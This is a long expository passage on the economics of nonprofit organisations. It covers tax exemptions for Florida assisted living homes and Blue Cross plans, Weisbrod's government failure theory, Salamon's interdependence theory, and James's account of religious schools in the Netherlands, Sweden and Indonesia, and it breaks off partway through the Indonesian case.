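In 2006 the Florida legislature moved the regulation of assisted living facilities to a different chapter of state law. These facilities provide housing, meals and personal care, mostly for older people. The main property tax exemption for nonprofit homes still referred to the old chapter, so nonprofit assisted living facilities could no longer claim it. The legislature restored the exemption in July 2017. The facilities lost the exemption because of a drafting mistake, not because of how they were performing, so the change is a better experiment than most tax reforms.

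Sarah Larson and Deborah Carroll studied this episode in *Now You're Tax-Exempt, Now You're Not*. They first compared 194 nonprofit facilities with 2,888 for-profit ones. The nonprofits were larger, averaging 60 beds compared with 32, and regulators had sanctioned them less often. About 74 percent of the nonprofits employed their own nurses, compared with 38 percent of the for-profits.

They then used the tax returns of the nonprofits' owners, mostly from 2002 to 2018, to see whether the owners' finances changed with the share of their property that was exempt. They looked at ten measures:

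- total expenses, total revenue, gross receipts and net income
- donations
- pay for officers and for other staff
- debts, net assets and retained earnings

Nine of the ten measures showed no statistically significant effect. The tenth, total expenses, was significant only at the lenient 10 percent level, and chance alone would produce about one such result in ten. The direction of that effect is also unclear, because the estimated curve slopes down at low levels of exemption and up at high ones.

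Larson and Carroll's study is reasonable evidence that the repeal didn't cause a financial crisis among the owners, but weaker evidence that the exemption was worthless to them. Some homes could claim other exemptions, which over the whole period covered about as much of the owners' property value as the repealed one. Many owners also had other operations, and the largest spent more than $1 billion a year, so a tax on one facility could easily be too small to notice in their accounts.

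The study also can't show how many nonprofits closed. It included only facilities that had held a licence at some point in the previous five years, so any that closed soon after 2006 would be missing. The comparison of sanctions and nurses comes from a single period, so it can't show whether care got worse while the homes were paying the tax.

### Blue Cross after 1986

Blue Cross and Blue Shield plans began in the 1930s as nonprofit insurers, Blue Cross for hospital bills and Blue Shield for doctors' bills. They charged all their customers the same rate. Commercial insurers stayed out at first because they didn't know whether hospital insurance could cover its costs. The tax authorities exempted the plans as "social welfare" organisations, a different category from charities.

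Commercial insurers entered the market in the 1940s, and over time the plans came to resemble them. When Congress was considering whether to end the exemption, its audit office, GAO, asked five commercial insurers whether they would have accepted 129 high-risk people whom the plans had insured. Of these people, 67 percent could have got coverage from at least one of the five, and the rest from none, according to *Comparing Blue Cross and Blue Shield Plans With Commercial Insurers* (1986). Both kinds of insurer set prices in the same way for large employers, which provided most of the business. The plans replied that they used surpluses from large employers to subsidise high-risk customers, and that they couldn't afford to keep doing so if Congress taxed them.

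Congress ended the full exemption for Blue Cross plans in the Tax Reform Act of 1986, and they became taxable in 1987. However, a plan can still deduct the amount by which 25 percent of its yearly claims and related expenses exceeds its surplus at the start of the year, so it benefits only if it has a small surplus relative to its costs. A plan with $1 billion of these costs can deduct $50 million from its taxable income if its surplus is $200 million, but nothing if its surplus is $250 million or more. The deduction was still in the Internal Revenue Code in September 2026.

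Congress also let the plans value their existing assets at 1987 market prices, so they would not owe tax on gains from their exempt years. Some states still have their own exemptions. Maryland does not charge nonprofit medical plans its insurance premium tax, according to *Premium Tax and Other Assessments* (2025), a chart from NAIC, the association of state insurance regulators.

The Blue Cross plans were slow to become for-profit companies. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, which owns the names, required its licensees to be nonprofits until June 1994. The IRS's *Conversion of Nonprofit Organizations* (2008) describes how some plans worked around the rule by setting up for-profit subsidiaries under a nonprofit parent. The Milbank Quarterly's *In This Issue* dates the first conversion to 1993, in California. Fourteen plans had converted by 2003, according to the economist Nancy Beaulieu,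 who writes that the association's rule change "touched off" the trend.

The timing fits that explanation much better than the tax explanation. Plans had paid federal income tax for seven years before the association changed its rule, and conversions spread soon afterwards. But those seven years are not good evidence that plans were happy to remain nonprofit, since a plan that converted openly would have lost the Blue Cross name. The rule change probably wasn't an independent cause, because the association's members were the plans themselves, and some were already looking for ways round the rule.

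The 1986 law may still have encouraged conversion by making it cheaper. Before 1987, a plan that became a for-profit would have lost its whole tax exemption, but afterwards it would lose only the remaining relief. The IRS ruled that one plan lost this relief when it converted and issued shares, but let another plan keep it because that plan was still a nonprofit, even though it had lost its Blue Cross licence. Federal tax law therefore still favoured nonprofit plans, but less than before.

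Most plans didn't convert. The fourteen that did amount to less than a quarter of the 63 plans operating in 1996. (The number of plans fell to 41 by 2003, but much of that drop came from mergers.) Regulators in Maryland and Kansas rejected proposals to convert, and a plan in North Carolina withdrew its proposal.

Converting could also be expensive. State attorneys general often argued that a plan's wealth belonged to the public and had to go to charity when the plan became for-profit. In Georgia, the insurance commissioner let the local plan give shares to its policyholders instead. Community groups sued, and the plan agreed to transfer about $80 million to a new charitable foundation (Consumer Reports, 2013).

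Conversion seems to have changed the insurers less than critics feared. Hall and Conover (2003), in *The Impact of Blue Cross Conversions*, found little evidence that converted plans raised prices faster than medical costs or became much more selective about customers. *Does it Matter if Your Health Insurer is For-Profit?* examined conversions in 11 states and found no significant effect on average premiums, although premiums rose where the converting plan had a large market share. These findings make contract failure a less convincing explanation for why the plans stayed nonprofit for so long. If customers had depended on nonprofit status for protection, conversion would probably have hurt them more widely.

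### Entry, operation and exit

| Case | Tax change | Entry | Operation | Exit from nonprofit status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YMCAs | Simulated loss of property tax exemption | Falls by 26%, or 10% in the milder version | Fewer youth programmes | Not modelled |
| Florida assisted living | Real loss of a property tax exemption, 2006–2017 | Not studied | Almost no detectable effect | Not studied |
| Blue Cross and Blue Shield | End of full income tax exemption from 1987 | Not studied | Tax effect not isolated | 14 conversions by 2003, mostly after the 1994 rule change |

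The results for YMCAs and Florida can both be right. Suppose a new nonprofit home costs $5 million to build, borrows all of it at 6 percent, and expects to earn $350,000 a year before interest and property tax. Interest takes $300,000, so with an exemption the home has $50,000 left. A 2 percent property tax would cost $100,000 and turn that into a $50,000 loss, so the founders would probably not build. But an identical home that had already paid off its loan would still have $250,000 a year after the tax and little reason to close.

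As with hospitals, the kind of tax matters. The YMCA and Florida cases concern property tax, but Blue Cross plans became subject to income tax. According to the IRS, many plans reported operating losses in their first few taxable years. Those plans would have owed little at first, so the repeal of their exemption gave them no urgent reason to shut down or change their legal form.

A Blue Cross insurer that converts to for-profit status usually keeps its customers, staff and brand, but it is no longer barred from paying out profits. A nonprofit gym or care home that can't pay its tax bill might close, but a large insurer can sell shares and carry on. A count of lost nonprofits would therefore need to include both conversions, which make up most of what happened to Blue Cross, and closures, which could be how a small charity ends.

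If the exemption mainly affects entry, removing it should reduce the number of nonprofits slowly, because fewer new ones would open while existing ones stayed in business. Florida's licensing records could help test this. If nonprofits made up a smaller share of new homes between 2006 and 2017 than before or after, that would be evidence for an effect that Harrison and Seim could only simulate. Larson and Carroll studied the finances of existing owners and did not count openings.

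## American local charities and unmet demand for public goods

According to the government failure account, the demand for nonprofits comes from people who are repeatedly outvoted. A tax exemption makes a nonprofit cheaper to run but doesn't explain this demand. Weisbrod set out the model behind the account in *Toward a Theory of the Voluntary Non-Profit Sector in a Three-Sector Economy* (1972), which appeared as a book chapter in 1975.

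Researchers have since found slightly more nonprofits in places with more varied populations, as Weisbrod predicted. They have had less success showing that nonprofits shrink when governments spend more, partly because much government spending goes to nonprofits.

### What a majority vote leaves out

In Weisbrod's model, a government has to choose one quantity of a collective good, such as parks, for everyone. It can't charge each person what the good is worth to them, because people would deny liking parks if admitting it meant paying more. Some taxpayers therefore get more of the good than they want at the tax they pay, and others get less. In the simplest case, taxpayers split the bill equally and a majority decides the quantity.

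Suppose a town has seven voters, and each acre of park costs $700 a year, or $100 per voter. At that price one voter wants 1 acre, another wants 2, and so on up to 7. If the town has 3 acres, four voters will support adding a fourth. Only three will support a fifth, so the town stops at 4 acres. That is the amount the median voter wants, with three neighbours wanting more and three wanting less.

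In a second town, the voters want 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 and 5 acres. The median voter again wants 4, so both governments provide 4 acres, but they leave very different amounts of unmet demand.

| Town | Acres each voter wants | Public park | Voters who want more | Their shortfalls, added up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 4 acres | 3 | 6 acres |
| Similar | 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5 | 4 acres | 1 | 1 acre |

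Economists call this spread in what people want demand heterogeneity. Weisbrod's main prediction is that nonprofits will be more active in the mixed town. (An extra acre serves everyone at once, so a charity could satisfy all three voters by adding 3 acres, not 6. The total of 6 shows how much dissatisfaction there is. Weisbrod measured dissatisfaction in dollars, as the value people put on the missing acres minus the tax they would pay for them.)

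People who want more public goods than their town provides have options besides giving to a charity. They can move to a town with more parkland, but moving is expensive and people choose their homes for many other reasons, so most towns still have residents who want different amounts. They can also form a smaller government that taxes only themselves. American parks and libraries already get money from several levels of government. But a new government costs money to set up, and outsiders will use its park without paying.

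The remaining option is to buy a private substitute, such as a house with a big garden. Weisbrod had a long list of these: sprinklers instead of a fire service, radar on a ship instead of a lighthouse, locks and guard dogs instead of police. A private substitute gives its owner more control, but it does much less for the neighbours. (The voters who want less than 4 acres have fewer options. They can leave or campaign for lower taxes.)

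Private substitutes compete with charities for voters who are dissatisfied with public services. Weisbrod expected people to prefer these substitutes as their incomes rose, buying cars instead of riding buses and buying paperbacks instead of borrowing library books. A richer town might therefore have a lot of unmet demand for public goods but few charities.

Weisbrod also expected nonprofits to be rare where the service the government provides is a private good. An employment office mostly benefits the worker and the firm it matches, so people who want a better service have little reason to pool their money. In a survey of hiring by 75 Chicago firms between 1960 and 1963, almost 98 percent of workers found their jobs through private channels and nearly 2 percent through the public employment service. About half of 1 percent found them through churches, charities and other voluntary agencies.

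### Why gifts don't fill the gap

A charity can't tax people, so it has trouble collecting even from those who want what it offers. Suppose a fifth acre of park would be worth $150, $300 and $450 a year to the three voters who want it. Together they value it at $900, more than the $700 it costs. But none of them would pay $700 alone, and each would prefer to enjoy a park that the others had paid for, which economists call free-riding.

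Three neighbours might reach a deal to fund a park. The two who want it most know that it can't open without their contributions, although the third can give nothing without putting it at risk. Weisbrod thought that a few people with a large stake in a collective good could sometimes agree to provide roughly the right amount of it.

In a large town, bargaining like this is hopeless. In a town of 7,000 voters with the same mix of views, a new park might cost $700,000 a year and be worth $900,000 to the 3,000 people who want it. But someone who values the park at $450 and gives $300 pays for only about 1/2,300 of it. That share is worth 19 cents to the donor, so a person who cared only about the park would keep the $300.

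So unmet demand doesn't automatically produce charities, and those it does produce will usually be too small. Weisbrod called nonprofits a "second best" solution, worth having because the alternatives are inefficient too.

Weisbrod suggested several reasons why people give even when they could free-ride. One was social pressure. He thought the pressure to give to the Red Cross differed only in degree from the pressure to pay taxes. Donors may also enjoy giving, or the gratitude that follows. Some get something more tangible, such as their name on a hospital wing or, from one organisation, a "free" road atlas for a $3 donation. Free-riders miss out on these rewards, which helps to solve the free-rider problem.

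The size of a charity depends on how many people want more of the good and on how well the charity can persuade them to pay. A town can easily have high demand but a charity that is bad at raising money, or the reverse, which makes the government failure theory harder to test. *Acres for the Affluent* (Zuhlke, 2022) combines differences in demand and the resources that nonprofits need in one model.

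### Charity first, subsidy later

Weisbrod also predicted that nonprofits would usually provide a service before the government does, because people don't all start wanting it at once. If four of the seven voters want no park and the others want 1, 2 and 3 acres, the median voter wants zero and the government provides nothing. The three who want a park have to turn to a charity or to private substitutes. Later, perhaps because the town gets richer, a fourth voter starts to want a park and the government begins to provide one.

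For evidence, Weisbrod went to sixteenth-century England, where the government provided very few civilian services. Using the work of the historian W. K. Jordan, Weisbrod listed what private philanthropists paid for:

- schools, libraries and hospitals
- roads without tolls, bridges and docks
- public parks, waterworks and drainage canals
- fire-fighting equipment
- care for prisoners and the poor

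Modern governments provide nearly all of these. Private interests at the time also pressed the central government to carry out projects they thought necessary.

The list is good evidence that charities can provide collective goods before governments do, but much weaker evidence for Weisbrod's explanation of why. Tudor England didn't set its spending by majority vote, so spending didn't follow a median voter's preferences and leave others dissatisfied. The government may have been unable to raise the taxes. Many donors also had religious motives, which would fit the explanation based on committed founders just as well.

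Once a charity exists, a majority may vote to subsidise it. In the town of seven voters, suppose the median voter values a fifth acre at $80. This is less than the extra $100 in tax each voter would pay for it, so the town won't provide the acre itself. If the government offers to pay half the cost on condition that a charity pays the rest, the tax falls to $50 each and the median voter gains $30. The three voters who want more parkland also support the plan, so it passes by four votes to three.

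The subsidy can also overcome free-riding. The voter who wants the acre most values it at $450 and, with the subsidy, would pay $50 in tax. Even if this voter also gave the charity all of the remaining $350, they would be $50 better off. Without the subsidy, they would have had to give $700, which is more than the acre is worth to them.

Weisbrod used this argument to explain the Hill-Burton Act, under which the federal government gave nonprofit hospitals money for construction. He also used it to explain the charitable deduction, which covers gifts for health, education, charity and religion but not gifts to a private refuse collector or road builder. If Weisbrod was right, the tax relief and government failure explanations partly overlap, because voters who wanted a bit more of a collective good, but not at full price, would have had a reason to support tax relief for donors.

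If nonprofits supplement the government, nonprofit hospitals should provide the same kinds of service as public ones. Weisbrod classed emergency rooms, cancer research and care for the poor as partly collective because many people benefit from having them available. Among hospitals with fewer than 50 beds in 1969, 80.3 percent of public hospitals and 78.5 percent of nonprofit ones had an emergency department, compared with 58.7 percent of for-profit ones. Public and nonprofit hospitals were also more likely than for-profit ones to offer the other services Weisbrod classed as collective.

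The match between public and nonprofit hospitals wasn't perfect. Of the services, 60 percent were more common at government hospitals and 40 percent at nonprofits, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Weisbrod also hadn't yet controlled for community size or the other hospitals in the area. The result describes what nonprofit hospitals did in 1969, which may have little to do with why people founded them.

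### More nonprofits in diverse places

Nobody knows how many acres of park each voter in a town wants. Researchers instead measure how much residents differ in traits such as religion, ethnicity, age and income, and assume that people who differ in these ways also want different things from government.

Weisbrod tried an early version of this test on the whole United States, using 24 observations between 1929 and 1969. He tested whether non-defence government spending took a smaller share of national output when the population was more diverse. It did on five of the six measures of diversity, but the relationship was statistically significant only for religion and race. With 13 variables and so few observations, the test couldn't separate their effects very well.

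It also didn't measure quite the right thing. The government provides 4 acres in both imaginary towns. Diversity increases how much parkland people want beyond that, so it lowers the government's share of all parkland without necessarily making the government smaller.

Later researchers mostly counted nonprofits or their staff and money. Lu (2017), in *Does Population Heterogeneity Really Matter to Nonprofit Sector Size?*, pooled 491 estimates from 37 studies of how diversity relates to the size of the nonprofit sector. Of these, 265 were positive, 194 negative and 32 zero. The average correlation was 0.034, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.018 to 0.050. Squaring that average gives the share of variation in sector size associated with diversity, about a tenth of 1 percent.

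The result depends a good deal on the kind of diversity.

| Kind of diversity | Estimates | Average correlation with nonprofit size | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 42 | 0.147 | Yes |
| Language | 11 | 0.147 | Yes |
| Education | 45 | 0.072 | Yes |
| Age | 57 | 0.059 | Yes |
| Ethnicity | 144 | 0.020 | Yes |
| Income | 65 | 0.016 | No |
| Employment status | 65 | −0.037 | Yes |

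The result for income is the most disappointing one for Weisbrod's theory, because rich and poor people surely want different amounts of many public services. Private substitutes may partly explain this result. The rich can buy a garden or hire a guard, while the poor may want more from the government but have little to give to a charity.

Religion and language have the strongest correlations, but even a correlation of 0.147 corresponds to only about 2 percent of the variation. Religious diversity produces both unmet demand and founders, so the result for religion doesn't favour Weisbrod's theory over James's.

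The average probably understates the link a little, because Lu entered zero when a study reported only that an effect was not significant. When a study gave only asterisks for significance, Lu used the smallest value that would reach that level. The confidence interval may also be too narrow, because the estimates are not independent. One study supplied 50 of the 491 estimates, all from the same American counties in the same year.

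The average may also be small because diversity both increases the demand for nonprofits and makes them harder to organise. Lu cites research showing that people in more diverse communities trust each other less, join fewer groups and give less to community organisations. If both effects are real, they would largely cancel out, and a correlation near zero could hide a strong demand of the kind that Weisbrod described. Defending the theory this way requires measuring the two effects separately, which most of the pooled studies didn't do.

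Most of the studies also compared places at a single date. As with hospitals and taxes, a state might have many nonprofits for historical reasons unrelated to its present population. Matsunaga and Yamauchi (2004), in *Is the Government Failure Theory Still Relevant?*, dealt with this better by following the American states from 1992 to 1999, which gave them 400 observations. They compared the number of charities with diversity in age, ethnicity, employment and urban or rural residence.

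Matsunaga and Yamauchi's preferred model controls for permanent differences between states and for changes that affected all the states in a given year. It therefore tests whether a state gained more charities than others when its own population became more diverse, and they found that diversity had a positive effect. This is better evidence than a comparison of Connecticut with Texas, but eight years is a short time for a state's population to change, and something else may have changed along with it. For instance, a booming state could attract both newcomers and new charities.

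The form of democracy may matter too. Weisbrod's model fits a system in which the majority decides and the minority gets nothing extra. Where parties share power in proportion to their votes, a minority may be able to get public funding for the services it wants. Lu notes that diversity could then raise public spending and leave less for nonprofits to do.

### Governments as partners

The political scientist Lester Salamon described nonprofits as relying heavily on government money. Salamon and Toepler (2015), in *Government–Nonprofit Cooperation*, point out that Weisbrod's theory suggests instead that nonprofits live on gifts and work where the government doesn't. By the late 1980s, government support for American nonprofits had reached about four times the level of private charitable support. In several European countries, including Germany and the Netherlands, nonprofits account for 10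 to 15 percent of the labour force and get 60 to 70 percent of their money from the government.

Government funding of American nonprofits dates back at least to the seventeenth century, when the Massachusetts legislature created Harvard College and supported it with a tax on corn. In 1898, private charities received 60 percent of what New York City spent on caring for paupers and prisoners.

Salamon's explanation, interdependence theory, starts with the weaknesses of charities, which he called "voluntary failure". Charities can't raise enough money, partly because of free-riding, and what they raise is often not where people need it most. They tend to favour particular groups, so others get nothing. Donors decide who deserves help, and recipients have no right to it. Charities that rely on volunteers may also lack professional skills.

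A government can make up for these weaknesses by taxing free-riders, paying for trained staff, and giving every citizen a legal right to a service. But large public agencies are often slow and inflexible, while a local charity may already have a building, volunteers and experience of the problem. So the government pays the charity to do the work. By the start of this century, only 5 percent of the American federal government's activity consisted of providing goods and services directly. Most of the rest went through grants, contracts, loan guarantees and other indirect means.

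Salamon and Toepler also argue that charities normally respond to a new problem before the government does, because a handful of people can start a charity while a public programme needs officials, a law and a budget. Weisbrod's 1972 paper makes the same prediction and also explains why voters might subsidise charities, so it seems unfair to present the point about timing as a correction to him. Salamon and Weisbrod do disagree about what happens once the government responds. Weisbrod expects nonprofits to have less to do as the government's own service grows, whereas Salamon argues that the government's entry into a field often allows nonprofits to grow.

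### Does public spending replace nonprofits?

If the government in the mixed town increases the park from 4 acres to 5 while nobody's wishes change, the total shortfall drops from 6 acres to 3, and some donors to the park charity will stop giving. Economists call this crowding out. Weisbrod's theory therefore predicts that nonprofits should be more active where demand is more varied and less active where the government provides more.

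Salamon and colleagues compared 22 countries in a study published in 2000. They found that religious diversity made no difference to the size of the nonprofit sector, which was larger in countries with higher government social spending. Salamon and Anheier had also found little effect of diversity in an earlier comparison of eight countries.

Matsunaga, Yamauchi and Okuyama (2010), in *What Determines the Size of the Nonprofit Sector?*, reanalyzed the data from the 22 countries. They objected that Salamon and colleagues had tested one influence at a time, so other influences, such as a country's wealth, could distort the results. They looked at health and education separately, which gave them 44 observations, and accounted for income per person, political freedom and the government's share of nonprofits' revenue. They measured the sector's size as paid nonprofit jobs as a share of all jobs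 outside agriculture.

Public spending now had the effect that Weisbrod expected. Where government spending on health or education was 1 percent higher (for example, 5.05 percent of national output instead of 5 percent), the nonprofit workforce was about 1.65 percent smaller. Religious diversity still had no significant effect.

Matsunaga and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the government failure theory held. Their model gave health and education different baseline levels of nonprofit employment, and they took this difference as a sign of diversity in demand that the religious measure had missed. This inference is hard to accept because hospitals and schools need different numbers of staff and have different histories. A gap between the two industries is therefore very weak evidence of how much people's wishes vary within a country.

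The spending result is more useful, but the effect of public spending disappeared when Matsunaga and colleagues included volunteers in the nonprofit workforce. They warn that the figures for volunteers are less reliable. Still, one would expect to find volunteers in an organisation that dissatisfied citizens had set up, so a test that supports the theory only when it leaves them out isn't strong evidence for it. The 44 observations also hold less information than 44 independent ones would, because they come from splitting each country in two, and both halves have the same figures for religious mix and average income.

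Paarlberg and Zuhlke (2019), in *Revisiting the Theory of Government Failure in the Face of Heterogeneous Demands*, tested whether people in diverse places vote for a smaller government because they can't agree on what it should do, and whether nonprofits then grow to replace it. They generally found the opposite. More diversity went with larger government, and larger government went with a larger nonprofit sector, though this varied with the type of good.

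This is a problem for the chain that Paarlberg and Zuhlke tested, but a smaller one for Weisbrod's original model. The governments of the mixed and the similar town both provide 4 acres, so diversity increases unmet demand there without shrinking the government. The model therefore doesn't require diversity to make government smaller. Why nonprofits should grow along with government is harder to explain with the model.

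Researchers have also tested the two views together on American human service nonprofits. Their dataset, built from tax returns, separated government money from private gifts, which older studies had usually combined. Government funding did more than private donations to increase the number of nonprofits, which favours Salamon's account, at least for human services. But the number of nonprofits may also affect government funding, because governments can fund nonprofits more easily where many already exist.

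### What a positive link means for Weisbrod

Public spending and nonprofits could grow together for several reasons even if the median voter model is correct, so such growth would not by itself show that Weisbrod was wrong.

People in some places want more of everything. Take a third town, where the voters want 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 acres. The median voter wants 8 acres, twice as many as in the mixed town, and the shortfalls add up to 12 acres of unmet demand, also twice as many. A researcher who compared the two towns would find more charity in the one with more public spending, even though adding a public acre in either town would reduce the need for charity.

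Another problem is that Weisbrod counted any service the government financed as government provision, no matter who did the work. If a city pays a charity to run a shelter, the shelter counts as government provision in Weisbrod's model, but its staff count as nonprofit employees in most of the data. Public spending on such contracts therefore increases the measured size of the nonprofit sector almost automatically. This doesn't contradict the theory, but it suggests that the theory covers less of the sector than its fame implies.

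The voters' subsidy would also produce a positive link between public spending and the nonprofit's size. When the town pays half the cost of the charity's acre, public spending rises by $350 and the nonprofit grows. Dissatisfied voters and the public partnership both help explain this case, so it makes little sense to ask which theory is right.

A positive link counts against Weisbrod if it holds for the government's own services, leaving out grants to nonprofits and holding people's wishes constant. None of these studies isolates that case cleanly. The most reasonable conclusion is that unmet demand explains why some people start charities and give to them, while public money explains much of the charities' size, especially in health and social care.

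The two accounts differ most about what happens when a government cuts its budget. Suppose the mixed town closes one acre of its park. The shortfalls rise from 6 acres to 10, so a charity funded by gifts should find more donors. A charity that the town pays to look after the park would lose money immediately. Both count as nonprofits in the national statistics, so the total could rise, fall or stay the same.

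## Religious schools across countries and in Indonesia

Estelle James uses religion to explain who opens nonprofit schools and why the owners give up the right to profits. Unmet demand can explain why some parents want a different school from the one the state offers, but it doesn't explain either of these choices by the founders.

Private schools are common in many of the countries where James's theory predicts them, but comparisons between countries can't show whether this is because founders are keen to open them or because parents are keen to use them. A study of Indonesia comes closer to separating the two explanations. The government built about 61,000 secular primary schools there in the 1970s, and Islamic groups responded by opening more schools of their own.

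### Why a church opens a school

A business opens a school if it expects to make a profit, but a church might open one that barely covers its costs, because children spend years there while they are forming their beliefs. Such a founder gives up little by choosing the nonprofit form, which can bring gifts, subsidies and the trust of parents. The theory also predicts that religious nonprofits will be rare in industries such as shoe manufacturing, which might earn a church some money but wouldn't help it spread its faith.

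Some founders open religious schools to avoid losing children to another denomination's school. If Lutherans open a school in a town that also has Catholics, the local priest may respond by opening a Catholic one. Public schools can prompt the same response. When they spread across the United States in the nineteenth century, they were officially open to every denomination, but many Catholics objected to how they taught religion and morals. In 1884 the Catholic bishops met in Baltimore and strengthened the Church's commitment to its own school system.

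### Too few places, or the wrong kind

James distinguishes two reasons why parents go outside the public system. One is excess demand, where parents would use a public school but there aren't enough places. The other is differentiated demand, where places are available but parents want a different kind of school, often a religious one.

Suppose a town has 1,000 children and 700 public places. The other 300 must go to a private school or stay at home. If the government adds 300 places, most of the private schools will lose their pupils. A second town has 1,000 public places for 1,000 children, but the parents of 300 want a Catholic education. Adding public places there won't draw those children out of private schools. Both towns might start with 30 percent of pupils in private schools, so we can't tell from the private share alone which kind of demand a town has.

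Excess demand also does very little to explain a private school's legal form. Parents who can't get a public place might accept any decent school, and a for-profit company could open one. James attributes the large share of nonprofits among private schools to religious founders.

### Private enrolment across countries

In *Why is there proportionately more enrollment in private schools in some countries?*, James (1993) tried to explain two patterns. Private schools had a systematically larger share of secondary pupils in developing countries than in developed ones. Among countries at a similar stage of development, the private share at a given level of schooling varied so much that it looked random.

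James attributed the first pattern to excess demand. Governments in developing countries spent little on secondary schools, and the pupils they turned away went to private ones. She attributed the second pattern to cultural diversity, above all religious diversity, which creates both demand for different kinds of schools and founders who start nonprofit ones.

James also tried to explain the low spending by family size. In developing countries, many families choose to have a lot of children and can afford to invest only a little in each. These families strongly influence collective decisions, so public spending on secondary education stays low.

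A stripped-down version of this argument has two equations:

P = a + bR − cG

G = k − mF − nP

P is the private share of pupils, R is religious diversity, G is public spending on schools, and F is the share of families with many children. The last term allows the private share to affect public spending, since parents who already pay for private schools may not want to pay higher taxes for public ones. If n is zero, a researcher can estimate spending first and then use it to explain the private share. If n isn't zero, the researcher has to estimate the two together to avoid mistaking some of the effect of private schools on spending for the effect of spending on private schools. James ran the regressions both ways, and the results were consistent with both hypotheses.

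This evidence supports the theory, but it has limits. The private share includes for-profit schools as well as nonprofit ones. Countries with different religions also differ in many other ways. Schools may also have increased religious diversity. If missionaries opened schools a century ago and converted many of the pupils, those schools helped create the religious mix that is supposed to explain why they exist.

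Matsunaga and colleagues found no significant religious effect in their data on nonprofit jobs, which is another reason for caution. However, their sample was small enough that they could have missed a real effect.

### The Netherlands and Sweden

James compared the Netherlands with Sweden, another rich country with a large welfare state. Most Swedes belonged to a single Lutheran state church, while the Dutch were divided among Catholics, several Protestant churches and liberals who wanted the state to be neutral among the churches. James's theory predicts that the Netherlands would have many more private schools, and it did. In 1950, 73 percent of Dutch primary pupils attended a non-public school, usually a religious one (Dronkers 1996, *Dutch public and religious schools between state and market*).

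The Dutch state pays for these schools. In the nineteenth century, parents who preferred a religious school had to pay for it on top of the taxes that supported public ones. Catholics and orthodox Protestants formed political parties to fight this, and in 1917 they won a constitutional guarantee of equal funding. It covered only primary schools at first, but by 1972 the state was fully funding even the Catholic and Protestant universities. (The constitutional status of school choice isn't unique to the Netherlands. Belgians also regard public funding for it as a basic right, according to Brookings (2016), a research institute in Washington.)

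Private boards run almost 70 percent of Dutch schools, and the government funds all schools (Patrinos, 2014, *Private Education Provision and Public Finance*). As conditions of this funding, the state controls examinations, salaries and capital spending, and religious schools may not use extra income to make classes smaller.

The effects of religion and the subsidy on the Dutch result are hard to separate. Religious schools existed before equal funding, and religious voters created the subsidy, so religion is arguably the deeper cause. But the schools would probably have far fewer pupils if parents had to pay the full cost. Weisbrod defines government provision by who pays, and by that definition the Netherlands has hardly any private schooling.

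The schools also kept their pupils as religion declined. The share of the Dutch population belonging to no church rose from 17 percent in 1947 to 40 percent in 1995. The Christian democratic parties' share of the vote fell from 55 percent in 1948 to less than 30 percent in 1994. Religious unions, clubs and hospitals declined too, but non-public schools still had 68 percent of primary pupils in 1993.

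Dronkers considers several explanations for this. Fees can't explain much, because religious schools charged only about 200 guilders extra on average, mostly for extracurricular activities. Their pupils were also no more able on average. Political protection helped the schools, but parents were free to go elsewhere. Only about 30 percent of parents gave religious reasons for choosing a religious school. Many of the others seem to have liked the schools' broader idea of education, which included discussing secular values that public schools tended to avoid. Religious schools also got better results partly because their boards and teachers had closer informal relations.

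Religious commitment is more visible in the founding of new schools. The state funds schools by the number of pupils, so any group that finds enough willing parents can open one. Orthodox Protestants, Muslims and Hindus have all done this, sometimes against the wishes of the established religious school organisations. Non-religious parents had the same right and were, on average, better educated and better connected politically, but they didn't expand non-religious schooling in the same way. Dronkers concludes that they no longer minded sending their children to religious schools. That sounds right, and the pattern fits James's theory, because the groups that did open schools had a faith to pass on.

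In the Netherlands, the commitment of founders therefore better explains why religious schools opened than why they have lasted. Local boards run the schools and largely choose their own new members, and the state pays for each pupil. A school can therefore last without many believers as long as it has a steady supply of pupils.

*Changing Focus or Changing Role?*, a study of Swedish nonprofits in the 1990s, reports that they received a smaller share of their money from the government than nonprofits in most other countries in the same international survey. It cites James among the researchers who had, by contrast, described Swedish nonprofits as few and highly dependent on the state. The government's share was small because education, health care and social services were only a minor part of the Swedish nonprofit sector. The main organisations worked in culture and recreation or represented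 interest groups. Swedes evidently did found nonprofits, but few of these were schools. James's theory predicts roughly this for a country without competing churches, but one would also expect it if the public schools already satisfied most parents.

### Parents or founders?

Religious diversity affects parents and founders at the same time, so two countries, or even fifty, can't easily show which of them matters more.

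Cohen-Zada and Elder (2017), in *Religious Pluralism and the Transmission of Religious Values through Education*, use American data to study parents' demand for religious schools. In their model, parents choose these schools partly to limit their children's contact with competing religions. As a religious group becomes a larger share of the local population, a smaller fraction of its members should therefore use religious schools. Catholic parents in a town that is 80 percent Catholic may be content with a public school, because most of the other pupils will be Catholic. If Catholics are only 10 percent of the town, a Catholic school does much more to limit contact with other religions. Religious diversity can thus raise demand for religious schools even if founders are no more eager to open them.

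A small piece of algebra shows the difficulty. Suppose parents want a + bD − p places in religious schools, where D is religious diversity and p is the fee. Founders offer c + dD + p places. Here b measures how diversity affects parents and d how it affects founders. When the number of places wanted equals the number offered, it is

Q = [a + c + (b + d)D] / 2

A regression of private places on diversity can therefore measure only the sum of b and d. The result could be the same whether diversity affected parents, founders or both.

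Fees could help, because in this model they are

p = [a − c + (b − d)D] / 2

If diversity affects parents more than founders, religious schools should be more expensive in diverse places, and if it affects founders more, the schools should be cheaper there. This test only works if fees respond to supply and demand, but the Dutch state pays for religious schools, and many religious schools elsewhere deliberately keep their fees low.

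Another approach is to find a sudden change in public schools, or in the money available to religious founders, while the religious mix stays much the same. Both changes occurred in Indonesia in the 1970s.

### Indonesia's new public schools

Bazzi, Hilmy and Marx (2025), in *Religion, Education, and the State*, study how Islamic schools responded when the government built public primary schools on a huge scale. Indonesia has more than 230 million Muslims, and Islamic schools teach about a fifth of its 60 million pupils. They come in three main kinds:

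- madrasas, which are day schools that teach ordinary subjects but spend about a quarter of their time on religion
- boarding schools, which are older, less formal and devoted to the study of Islam
- Qur'an schools, which many children attend in the afternoon after a morning at public school

Independent local groups run most madrasas. The land usually comes from a waqf, a religious endowment whose assets can't be sold and may be used only for religious or charitable purposes. This has a similar effect to the American nondistribution constraint, since the founder can't take the wealth back. Madrasas are also cheap. In 2015, a year at a primary madrasa cost a family about $20, compared with $21 at a public primary school.

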